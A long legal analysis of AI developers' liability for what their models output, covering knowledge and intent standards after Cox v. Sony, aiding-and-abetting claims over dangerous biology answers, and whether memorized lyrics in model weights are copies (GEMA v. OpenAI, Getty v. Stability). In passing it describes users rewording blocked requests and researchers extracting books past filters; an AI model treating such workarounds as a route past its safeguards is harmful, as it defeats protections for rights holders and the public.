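Negligent entrustment is an older rule about giving a dangerous thing to the wrong person, such as handing car keys to a drunk friend. In *Barsness v. General Diesel* (Justia), the plaintiff used it against a crane supplier. The rule applies to a supplier who "knows or has reason to know" that the recipient is likely to use the thing in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm.

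The supplier's information has to concern the recipient. In the biology example, a test showing that the model could help build a weapon isn't enough, because the test isn't about any customer. Suppose the filter blocks a request for help growing a pathogen, an employee reads the conversation and finds it alarming, and the company leaves the account open. If the customer then rewords the request and gets an answer, the blocked attempt is the best evidence that the company had reason to know. An unread flag is much weaker evidence, since most flags may be false alarms. A court would also have to decide whether the rule, which concerns movable objects, applies to a hosted model that never leaves the developer's computers.

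### Red flags at YouTube

In the Second Circuit's *Viacom Int'l, Inc., Football Ass'n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012), media companies sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips. YouTube relied on section 512(c) of the copyright statute, a "safe harbor" that protects online services from liability for material they store for their users. A service that actually knows that material infringes, or is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", loses this protection unless it promptly removes the material or disables access to it. Lawyers call awareness of such facts "red flag" knowledge.

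The court held that both actual knowledge and red flag knowledge have to concern specific clips, because a company can't promptly remove a clip it can't identify. YouTube had actual knowledge if it believed a particular clip was infringing, and red flag knowledge if it was aware of facts that would have made the infringement in that clip obvious to a reasonable person. Because the two tests differ, the court rejected the media companies' argument that red flag knowledge would add nothing to actual knowledge unless it included a general awareness of infringement.

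This made some evidence much less useful. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. A bank advising Google, which bought YouTube in 2006, had estimated that more than 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only 10% of this was authorized. By the bank's estimates, more than half of YouTube's content was unauthorized (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The court held that such estimates were not enough by themselves.

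Emails about particular clips were more damaging. One founder reported that episodes of several named television shows were still on the site, and called such content "blatantly illegal". He also wrote about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, saying "we can remove it once we're bigger and better known". The court sent the case back to have the evidence examined more closely. YouTube won again because the trial judge found no knowledge of specific infringements, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*.

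Congress also didn't require a provider to monitor its service or look for infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. The Second Circuit concluded that general awareness can't create a broad duty to search, but that willful blindness to specific infringements still counts as knowledge. YouTube therefore didn't have to search its site for infringement, but if it strongly suspected that a particular clip was infringing, it couldn't deliberately avoid confirming the suspicion.

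The safe harbor probably doesn't cover the developer in the lyrics example, because its users didn't put the songs into the weights. The reasoning about specific clips is still relevant wherever the law expects a company to block a particular item. A developer that believes its model has memorized a third of the 1,000 songs on its list is in much the same position as YouTube with its surveys, because it doesn't know which songs to block. It could find out far more easily than YouTube could, by testing each song, but that matters only if it has a duty to look.

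### Reason to know in the *New York Times* case

In the *New York Times* lawsuit, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York took a broader view of knowledge. On April 4, 2025, he refused to dismiss claims by the *Times* and other publishers that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to their users' infringement. The *Times* dropped its claim against OpenAI after *Cox v. Sony* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026).

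OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the judge to require actual knowledge of specific infringements, or willful blindness to them. He described that as the Ninth Circuit's rule and applied the Second Circuit's instead, under which it was enough to "know or have reason to know" of users' infringement. That rule required more than a general awareness that infringement was possible, but not knowledge of specific infringements. The Second Circuit thus required specific knowledge for a service to lose its safe harbor, but not for a company without a safe harbor to be liable.

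Judge Stein found that the publishers had plausibly alleged "constructive, if not actual, knowledge". Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who may not have it. The complaints alleged that the companies knew they were training on copyrighted work, that "widely publicized" reports described users getting such work out of the models, and that OpenAI representatives had spoken of internal disagreements about copyright. The *Times* had also told the companies that their tools infringed its copyrights. The judge wrote that if all this was true, the companies "at a minimum had reason to investigate and uncover end-user infringement".

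That wording blurs the Restatement's distinction. Reason to investigate differs from reason to know, because an investigation may produce facts that nobody could have inferred beforehand. If reason to investigate is enough, the company in effect has a duty to look, and the ruling gives no basis for that duty.

Judge Stein was more forgiving about what the *Times* should have discovered. OpenAI argued that the newspaper had sued too late, because one of its reporters had written in November 2020 that OpenAI trained a model on nearly a trillion words from the internet. He replied that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and that the article didn't reveal that OpenAI had copied the *Times* in particular.

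OpenAI could reasonably complain that press coverage counted as notice to it but not to a newspaper that had published some of that coverage. But the reports about ChatGPT described the misuse at issue, and the *Times* had complained to the companies directly, whereas the 2020 article mentioned no copied works. Both questions also arose on a motion to dismiss, when a judge resolves doubts in the plaintiff's favor.

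### Research, complaints and tests as notice

A published extraction study gives a developer reason to know only if the developer has the study. GW Thompson Law raises the same problem about an exporter accused of acting with knowledge after an outsider sent it a tip-off it may never have read. A large AI company will struggle to claim that nobody there reads research on memorization. It can't claim this at all if the researchers wrote to it, as the team that extracted *Harry Potter* from four commercial systems did in September 2025.

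Most studies test somebody else's model, so the developer still has to infer what its own model has memorized. That inference is reasonable for a famous book that also appears many times in the developer's training data, but weak for an obscure one. A developer that read how little of Richard Kadrey's novel the open-weight models had memorized would have some reason to believe that its own model hadn't memorized it either.

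Complaints give better notice when they contain examples. If a letter includes the prompt, the date and the model's answer, the developer has reason to know that that version of the model reproduced the song. A letter that lists a publisher's whole catalogue and demands payment for training shows only that the publisher owns the songs.

A developer's own tests usually give it actual knowledge of what they cover. "Reason to know" matters more for songs it didn't test. Suppose a developer tests the 50 songs that appear most often in its training data, and the model recites 48 of them. A songwriter whose hit appears just as often but wasn't tested can argue that any competent engineer would infer that the model has memorized it too. If the developer had instead tested 50 songs at random and the model had recited 17, the developer could have inferred little about hers.

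The same reasoning applies in biology. If one model could give serious help with a weapon, its developer has reason to expect the same of a larger successor trained on similar data, even before testing it. Stopping the tests after an alarming result wouldn't remove that reason, because the developer would still have the result.

### Whether a filter answers the notice

A filter can help prove that a developer received a warning. If a publisher complains about a song on Monday and an engineer adds it to the blocklist on Wednesday, the developer can hardly deny receiving the complaint. A broad filter that was running before anyone complained proves much less.

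But under several of these rules, notice doesn't harm a company that responds to it. Section 512(c) allows a service that learns of infringing material to "remove, or disable access to" it, so if the service blocks a clip, it keeps its protection even if the file stays on its computers. If courts treated models the same way, a working filter would be a complete response to notice about a song, even with the song still in the weights. The *Concord* publishers themselves asked for an order requiring effective guardrails, according to a case summary by the law firm BakerHostetler. They also wanted to stop Anthropic from training future models on unauthorized copies of their lyrics, so they evidently didn't think a filter was enough.

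Whether blocking is enough therefore depends on what the developer had notice of. A working filter solves the problem if the publisher's letter complains that users are getting the song, but not if it complains that the weights contain an unlawful copy, because the filter leaves that copy in place. Under negligent entrustment, blocking one request may not be enough if the developer has good reason to think the customer will try again.

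A filter also addresses only what the developer knew when it installed the filter. A company whose system still reproduced books 90 days after the researchers' warning can't rely on the filter they bypassed, because the warning gave it reason to know that the filter fails.

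## Intent: why knowledge may not be enough

A songwriter who proves that a developer knew its users were getting her lyrics can still lose a claim of contributory infringement. For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*, decided on March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court replaced that rule with one that requires intent.

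### The case against Cox

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to catch people sharing songs illegally. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each with the IP address of a subscriber whose connection someone had used to infringe copyright.

Cox warned a subscriber after the second of these notices, suspended the service after further ones, and could permanently disconnect the subscriber after 13. It did so only 32 times in the period covered by the lawsuit, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands of people who hadn't paid their bills. Sony also pointed to statements by Cox employees who were fed up with the notices and wanted to protect the revenue from subscribers. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

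A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was a contributory infringer, because it had supplied a service knowing that the recipients would use it to infringe.

All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Seven of them joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, which holds that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

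- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
- **Tailoring:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement.

Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it wasn't enough.

### Ben-Hur, the Betamax and Grokster

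Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the inducement rule to a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, and theaters showed it. The Court held Kalem liable for those showings because it had advertised the film for that use. By contrast, the Court said, a liquor seller who merely knows or supposes that a buyer plans to use the drink unlawfully, and is indifferent to it, is not an accomplice.

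The tailoring rule comes from a 1984 case against Sony, which made the Betamax, an early home video recorder. People could use it to make and sell pirated copies of television programs, or to record a program and watch it later. The children's television host Fred Rogers testified that he was happy for families to record his show. The Court decided five to four that recording a program to watch later was lawful, so the machine had a substantial lawful use and Sony wasn't liable for selling it.

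In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that had some lawful uses. An appeals court thought those uses were enough to protect the companies, as lawful uses had protected Sony in the Betamax case. The Supreme Court disagreed. The Betamax decision stops a court from presuming bad intent just because people can misuse a product, but there was direct evidence that these companies had promoted their software as a tool for infringement.

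### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox wasn't liable but thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to inducement and tailoring. *Grokster* had expressly allowed for other kinds of fault that courts recognize outside copyright. She would have let the music companies try to prove that Cox aided and abetted infringement.

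She also objected that the decision ruins a bargain Congress made in 1998, when it offered internet providers a safe harbor from copyright liability if they adopted a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that isn't liable even when it cuts off nobody has little reason to accept that offer. Sotomayor imagined a customer who tells a shop that a more scrupulous provider disconnected him after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the shop could sell him a new connection without risking liability.

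The majority answered that the safe harbor only creates defenses and that, under the statute, a provider's failure to qualify doesn't count against it. That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why Congress would protect providers from a liability that hardly existed.

The same objection applies to output filters. If contributory infringement were the only possible claim, a developer could switch off its lyrics filter under *Cox*, provided it didn't advertise having done so. But developers also have to worry about direct and vicarious infringement, which *Cox* did not decide.

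### What remains of willful blindness

Willful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, so it can't establish contributory infringement if knowledge itself isn't enough. Suppose a songwriter can prove that a developer turned off its logs because its lawyers warned that the records would give it knowledge. Before *Cox*, she would have had a good chance of holding the developer liable for what its users did. Now her proof would establish only that the law should treat the developer as if it knew.

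Willful blindness still has a smaller role. The deep-fryer case, *Global-Tech*, was about inducement, and the Court treated Pentalpha's willful blindness as knowledge of the patent. The majority in *Cox* compares inducement in copyright with inducement in patent law, so a court could use willful blindness the same way in a copyright case. If a developer advertises that its chatbot will print the words of any hit song, and deliberately avoids finding out whether anyone has licensed them, willful blindness might prove that the developer knew it was encouraging infringement. The songwriter would still need the advertisement to prove the encouragement.

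On March 31, 2026, six days after *Cox*, a California trial court let a photographer's company continue its lawsuit against Twitter, now X. The company alleged that it had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific photographs and that Twitter did nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *Cox* because the defendant in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. The firm infers that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringements.

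That inference is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion, which rejects liability based only on knowledge and "insufficient action to prevent it", since insufficient action includes doing nothing. Twitter stores and displays the photographs, whereas Cox only carried data, but this is a better reason for holding Twitter liable as a direct infringer. If other courts follow the California ruling anyway, a developer that ignores letters about a particular song will be at risk, and a filter will be the simplest way to show that it responded.

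### What a filter shows about intent

In *Grokster*, the absence of a filter was part of the evidence against the file-sharing companies. According to Sotomayor's summary, they had also advertised to people who used earlier infringing services and made more money as more people used their software. The Court said in a footnote that it couldn't have held them liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement". A missing filter therefore strengthens other evidence of intent but doesn't prove intent on its own.

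*Cox* shows that precautions also count in a company's favor. The majority noted that Cox had "repeatedly discouraged" infringement with its warnings, suspensions and terminations. It described the dispute over whether Cox had really tried, including the 32 terminations, but decided the case without resolving it. A provider can evidently avoid liability for inducement without making an impressive effort to discourage infringement.

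A lyrics filter is good evidence that a developer doesn't want users to get lyrics. It may also show what the developer knew, as the publishers argued in *Concord v. Anthropic*, but after *Cox* that knowledge is no longer enough for contributory liability. Logs that show the filter failing every week prove at most that the developer should have done more. Careful developers therefore have less to fear from testing their models and keeping records, but careless ones benefit just as much, because without evidence of encouragement the claim fails even if they have no filter.

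A developer can encourage infringement even if it has a filter. Suppose it blocks lyrics by default, but its sales staff show customers how to turn the filter off and generate lyrics. Jurors could reasonably decide that the filter was for show. The evidence would be different if engineers merely complained in private that the filter was a nuisance. Cox's employees made similar complaints about the notices, and those complaints didn't encourage any subscriber to infringe.

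### Whether a model is like an internet connection

An AI developer that relies on *Cox* has to address how its business differs from an internet provider's. Cox carries whatever its subscribers send, and the majority stressed that internet providers know little about how people use their connections and can't directly control that use. The developer of a hosted model receives every request, and its own model produces the answer.

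Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax over videos of their characters made with its video generator, Hailuo AI. They allege that the videos often include costumes, accessories and background details that the user never asked for, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). An internet connection adds no such details, which weakens the comparison between an AI developer and an internet provider. The comparison with the Betamax has a similar weakness, because a model that has memorized a song already contains what the user needs to copy it, while a new recorder comes with blank tape.

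These differences matter less to a contributory claim than they might seem to. Under *Cox*, liability depends on whether the provider encouraged infringement or sold something with no substantial lawful use, not on how closely it was involved. A chatbot that helps people write letters and computer programs has plenty of lawful uses. The developer's close involvement is a better argument for holding it directly liable. If its model composed the infringing text, it is strange to treat the user as the infringer and the developer as a mere helper.

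The newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI provides some evidence about how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 in which ChatGPT had repeated the newspapers' articles word for word, or about one in 830,000. The newspapers' experts found even lower rates. They also tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models the public can't use. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each of these.

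This is one side's account, written to support OpenAI's claim that training on the articles was fair use. Most conversations have nothing to do with news, so a low rate across all of them is expected. OpenAI's safeguards were also operating during these conversations, so the rate is a poor guide to what the weights retain. But the tailoring test concerns what people can lawfully do with the product. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, it would be about one conversation in 830, and ChatGPT would still have uses other than infringement.

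A plaintiff may do better by challenging one part of a product rather than the whole. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts, or small programs, for downloading a dataset that included pirated books and preparing it for training. NVIDIA argued that the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building AI models, which had many lawful uses. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in May 2026 the court considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

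A songwriter would have trouble using this argument to treat the model's memorized copy of her song as a separate part of the model. NVIDIA's scripts are distinct programs that the company could delete without changing the rest of the toolkit, but nobody can point to the weights that hold her song. The argument would work better against a product with a special "lyrics mode", or a model fine-tuned to recite songs and sold for that purpose.

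Under Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices took, a developer would be worse off than Cox. She thought Cox couldn't have intended to help with particular infringements because each notice identified an internet connection, not a person. The infringer could have been anyone in the house, or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. A developer that hosts its model can often connect a conversation to an account and read what the user asked for. If it knows that one account extracts songs every night and leaves the account open, it lacks the ignorance that saved Cox in her analysis.

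### How the claims against AI companies have fared

Several plaintiffs gave up their contributory claims within months of *Cox*. The claims that have survived so far rely on something other than what a company knew about its users.

| Defendant | Who allegedly infringed | Main basis of the claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users of Claude | Knowledge of users' infringement | Music publishers dropped the claim in April 2026 |
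| OpenAI and Microsoft | Users of ChatGPT and related products | Knowledge and material contribution | Newspapers dropped the claim, and the judge dismissed it permanently in August 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, when it trained its models | Inducement and tailoring | The judge refused to let two newspaper groups add the claim |
| NVIDIA | Customers | Scripts with no lawful use | The claim survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026 |
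| MiniMax | Users of Hailuo AI | Advertising with the studios' characters | The claim survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026 |
| Midjourney | Users of its image generator | Alleged promotion of infringement | Midjourney asked for judgment in July 2026 |

According to the law firm McKool Smith, the *Concord* publishers told Anthropic the night before its brief was due that they were dropping their claims.

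Unlike the publishers, the *Times* gave a reason. *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) pointed out that the federal courts in New York had recognized three kinds of contributory infringement: inducement, tailoring, and knowledge combined with material contribution. Judge Stein's 2025 decision for the newspapers relied on the third, which *Cox* has now ruled out. The *Times* did not argue that OpenAI had encouraged its users to copy articles.

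The *Times* accused Microsoft, which had supplied the computers OpenAI used for training, of inducing infringement and providing a service tailored to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes the newspaper's allegation that Microsoft "built this platform exclusively for OpenAI" and selected material so that the newspaper's work was overrepresented. An output filter does not answer this accusation, because the alleged infringer is OpenAI and the alleged infringement took place during training.

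Judge Stein ruled that the *Times* and the *Daily News* had shown no good cause for adding the new theory "at this late stage", according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). He did not decide whether the theory had merit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes his orders, which also dealt with a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis. He permanently dismissed most of that claim, but not the part about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, which he had earlier put on hold. Ziff Davis could bring that part again if it found evidence of inducement.

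Plaintiffs led by Advance Local Media have dropped their contributory claim too. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that most of the other contributory claims will also be dropped. The blog predicts that even inducement and tailoring claims will fail, and that tailoring claims will fail because AI models can produce so much that doesn't infringe.

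The MiniMax case shows what a successful allegation of inducement might look like. MiniMax called Hailuo AI a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios allege that it advertised with AI-generated pictures and videos of their superheroes, paid Instagram users to do the same, and continued after the studios sent it a letter of complaint. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld, ruling only on the allegations, held that such advertising would be enough for contributory liability. The alleged conduct closely resembles what Kalem did with *Ben-Hur*. A filter that blocked the superheroes would have been of little use to MiniMax if it was also using them in its advertisements.

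Midjourney argues that its case is different because there is no evidence that it displayed the studios' material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of intent and that Midjourney's motion ignores their claim of vicarious infringement, as MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. On September 29, another judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

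### Terrorist posts, guns and dangerous answers

If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the attack. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor discusses two recent Supreme Court decisions that make such a claim difficult.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack by hosting and recommending the group's posts and doing too little to find and remove them. The Court held that a company aids and abets a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services had only a remote connection to the attack.

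In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over shootings by drug cartels. The Court had "little doubt" that some dealers were selling guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. Mexico still lost, because it hadn't identified particular illegal sales or plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were making them. Another weakness in Mexico's case was that the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers. It is much harder for a plaintiff who can't point to particular crimes, because they have to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

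The developer in the biology example is in a stronger position than the social media companies were. Those companies were accused of removing too little, whereas the developer blocks every dangerous answer its filter recognizes. The victims could reply that a model which writes instructions for one attacker is much closer to the attack than a website that recommends a video to everyone, and that the developer has no distributors between itself and its users. These are fair points about how much the developer contributed, but they aren't evidence that it wanted the attack to succeed.

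Special treatment of a customer would be better evidence of intent, although the reason for it matters. If an attacker got through Anthropic's vetting for Mythos 5.1 by posing as a vaccine researcher, Anthropic would have given him more help than it gives the public, but its purpose would have been to support vaccine research. A developer that lifted its filter for a customer it knew was planning an attack would have no such explanation.

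### When near-certainty counts as intent

Intent usually suggests that a person wants something to happen, but the law sometimes defines it more broadly. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people who act knowing that a result is certain or "substantially certain" to follow count as having wanted it. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court can find that the giver intentionally aided the shooting even if he would have preferred that nobody got hurt.

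This rule would be far too broad if it covered predictions about large groups. Suppose a model has a million users, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to build a weapon with it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

The developer can be practically certain that somebody will try, but should think any particular user is almost certainly harmless. The gun manufacturers were in a similar position. Sotomayor therefore insists on "a sufficiently specific showing of knowledge", which usually means knowledge of a particular wrong and the person who commits it.

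A filter makes substantial certainty harder to prove. Even if the developer knows one customer is dangerous, it can't be certain of helping him if it honestly believes the filter will block the answers he needs. But suppose an employee reads a conversation in which the customer describes an attack he is planning, and she sees that the filter has failed and the model is giving him useful instructions. Her manager keeps the account open because the customer pays well. This is close to handing over the gun, and the filter is no defense because the developer knows it isn't stopping him.

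Willful blindness is a poor substitute for that kind of certainty, because a person can think an attack highly probable and still have real doubt that it will happen. A court that relied on the doctrine here would have to treat the developer's suspicion as knowledge, and then treat that knowledge as a desire for the attack. Sotomayor's opinion does not support combining the two steps.

Criminal law less readily treats certainty as intent. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is practically certain of causing a result acts knowingly, not purposely, and an accomplice must act with purpose. Federal law is less clear. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a shooting at a drug deal, the Supreme Court held that people intend a crime if they actively take part in it with full knowledge beforehand. The Court declined to decide whether a gun-shop owner has the required intent if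 he sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what the gun is for.

The developer that kept the dangerous customer's account open would resemble that shop owner, so even with facts this damaging to the developer, prosecutors couldn't be sure of convicting it of aiding and abetting. They would have a much weaker case against a developer that knew its model retained the capability, expected a few users to look for it, and was trying to block them.

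## Liability without knowledge: the copy that stays in the weights

A songwriter can sue a developer for its own copying without proving what the developer knew or intended. Direct copyright infringement is a strict-liability wrong, so ignorance is no defense, although it can affect the damages. In 1976 a federal judge held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by writing "My Sweet Lord", even though the judge thought Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously.

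A developer whose model has memorized a song may be in a similar position. If the weights contain an unlawful copy, the developer made it during training, and a filter that later blocks the song doesn't undo the copying. The songwriter doesn't need to show willful blindness, because she doesn't have to prove knowledge. She must still prove that the weights contain a copy in the legal sense. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on that question a week apart.

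### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were. It answered with altered but recognizable versions of the lyrics.

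OpenAI objected that GEMA's lawyers had provoked these answers, partly by using customized chatbots with instructions describing them as experts on song lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a model, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions, including one that asked for six times six and another that asked for a German goalkeeper's surname. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because it had to lead the model to the lyrics word by word, whereas GEMA had only asked for the song. They also ruled that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by coincidence.

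The judges held that song lyrics memorized in the model's weights are a reproduction. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and German courts accept any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible to the human senses, even indirectly. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards part of the original recording, and so is a JPEG file, even if it scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore didn't have to identify which numbers hold each song. It was enough that the model could recognizably reproduce the lyrics by generating probable sequences of tokens.

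GEMA had extracted the lyrics easily, but LG München I added that the result would have been the same if extraction had been difficult. A copy still counts as one even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. On that reasoning, a lyrics filter doesn't affect whether the weights contain the song, since the developer can always run the model without the filter.

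The judges also rejected OpenAI's main defense, which relied on the EU copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of works to find patterns). They accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but held that it doesn't cover a song that remains in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis.

The resulting order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them available in its chatbot's answers. A perfect output filter would satisfy only the second prohibition. A filter that looked only for exact matches would satisfy neither, because the order also covers adapted versions of the lyrics. Each violation can cost up to €250,000.

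OpenAI's knowledge did matter to the remedies. German law allows an injunction without proof of fault but requires intent or negligence for damages. Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* reports that the court found at least negligence, because OpenAI had known about the risk of memorization since 2021. The court also refused to give the company six months to comply. The article gives the damages as €4,620.70, but in the judgment that sum is GEMA's legal costs from before the lawsuit. The damages will depend on what OpenAI discloses about its revenue and its use of the songs.

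The judgment isn't final. The litigation tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### Getty's photographs in London

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained about both the model's training and the pictures it produced. Getty dropped the training claim for lack of evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim about outputs after Stability used a filter to block the prompts in question, in effect giving Getty what it could have won on that claim. Only the model itself remained in dispute.

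English law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that the model wasn't a copy of Getty's photographs because it didn't store or reproduce them. The weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images", according to a passage from her judgment that Lemley and Cooper quote.

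TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* calls storage "a huge point of disagreement" between the two courts. The Munich judges thought it irrelevant whether anyone called memorization "storage", as long as the model could reproduce the lyrics. The evidence also differed. GEMA showed that simple questions produced nine of its texts, while the best-known material Getty extracted was its own watermark, using prompts that copied the grammar and structure of its captions. An English judge who saw a model reproduce a whole song might well reach a different conclusion. In December 2025 Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal.

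### The missing American answer

American judges have rejected the broad claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it was trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that theory "nonsensical". According to Lemley and Cooper, no American court has yet decided the narrower question of whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized. The US Copyright Office reasoned in its 2025 report on AI training that weights are fixed in a physical medium, so protected material that a model has memorized is fixed there too. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this.

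The statute is of little help. It defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", meaning embodied stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. But it treats a work as fixed only when the embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, no unauthorized object could ever be an infringing copy. Courts have sensibly ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper treat it as a reason to look to logic and purpose instead of the bare text.

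Other software offers comparisons for deciding whether a model contains a work. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the novel. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates planets with an algorithm as the player arrives, and a court would probably not consider those planets already fixed in the game. A compressed music file is different because it plays the same song every time.

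Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model's weights if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel but not, as far as anyone can tell with present methods, of *Sandman Slim*.

The difficult cases are works that a model produces once in a thousand attempts. The model hasn't stored the other 999 answers, so it seems odd to say that it has stored the thousandth. Lemley and Cooper think such a work probably doesn't exist until the model produces it. But they add that a passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be far more likely than any other continuation, in which case a program that searches for the most likely sequence will return it every time.

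A model's weights could therefore come to count as containing a copy of a song because researchers invent a better way to extract it, even though the weights haven't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether the weights contain a copy depends on the state of the research. That fits awkwardly with strict liability, because a developer might search honestly and thoroughly, find nothing, and still turn out to have been distributing copies.

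### A copy that nobody can see

Lemley and Cooper apply their test to the model without its filters and consider the filters afterwards. If the unfiltered model readily produces a famous song, the copy in its weights infringes on its face, even if no customer ever sees a line of it, and the developer would then need a defense.

One possible defense is that the copying is de minimis, meaning too trivial to create liability. Courts usually use the term for very short extracts, but they have also excused copies that hardly anyone would notice, such as a copyrighted pinball machine in the background of a film scene. Lemley and Cooper suggest that guardrails might make a memorized work similarly unobservable if they prevent anyone from extracting it in practice.

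They concede that this would extend existing law, and they cite a study in which the de minimis argument usually failed. The comparison with the pinball machine is also imperfect, because the filmmakers had no more complete version of the machine to show, whereas the developer holds the whole song and can turn off the filter at any time. It is also hard to say how good the filter must be. A court would have trouble calling a copy inaccessible if researchers had extracted it from the filtered product for a few dollars, as they did with most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

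Lemley discloses that he used to represent the defendants in several of these lawsuits, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026. His conclusion that some models contain copies goes against those companies' interests, which makes it more persuasive. He and Cooper would prefer a law that ignored copies inside models and punished only infringing outputs, but they doubt that Congress would improve the law by revising it.

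### Information or a copy

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that existing law points in that direction. In their view, an extraction experiment shows that a model holds information about a work, not that it holds a copy. They give the example of an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. It contains as much information as the readable file, but arguably isn't a copy because nobody can retrieve the work.

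They also point out that researchers often prompt a model with the opening of the book they want to extract, whereas an ordinary PDF reader can display a book without being given any of its text. They compare extraction with experiments that reconstruct a picture from a scan of the viewer's brain. In those experiments a separate program fills in much of what the scan leaves out, and nobody would conclude from the result that there was a copy of the picture in the viewer's head.

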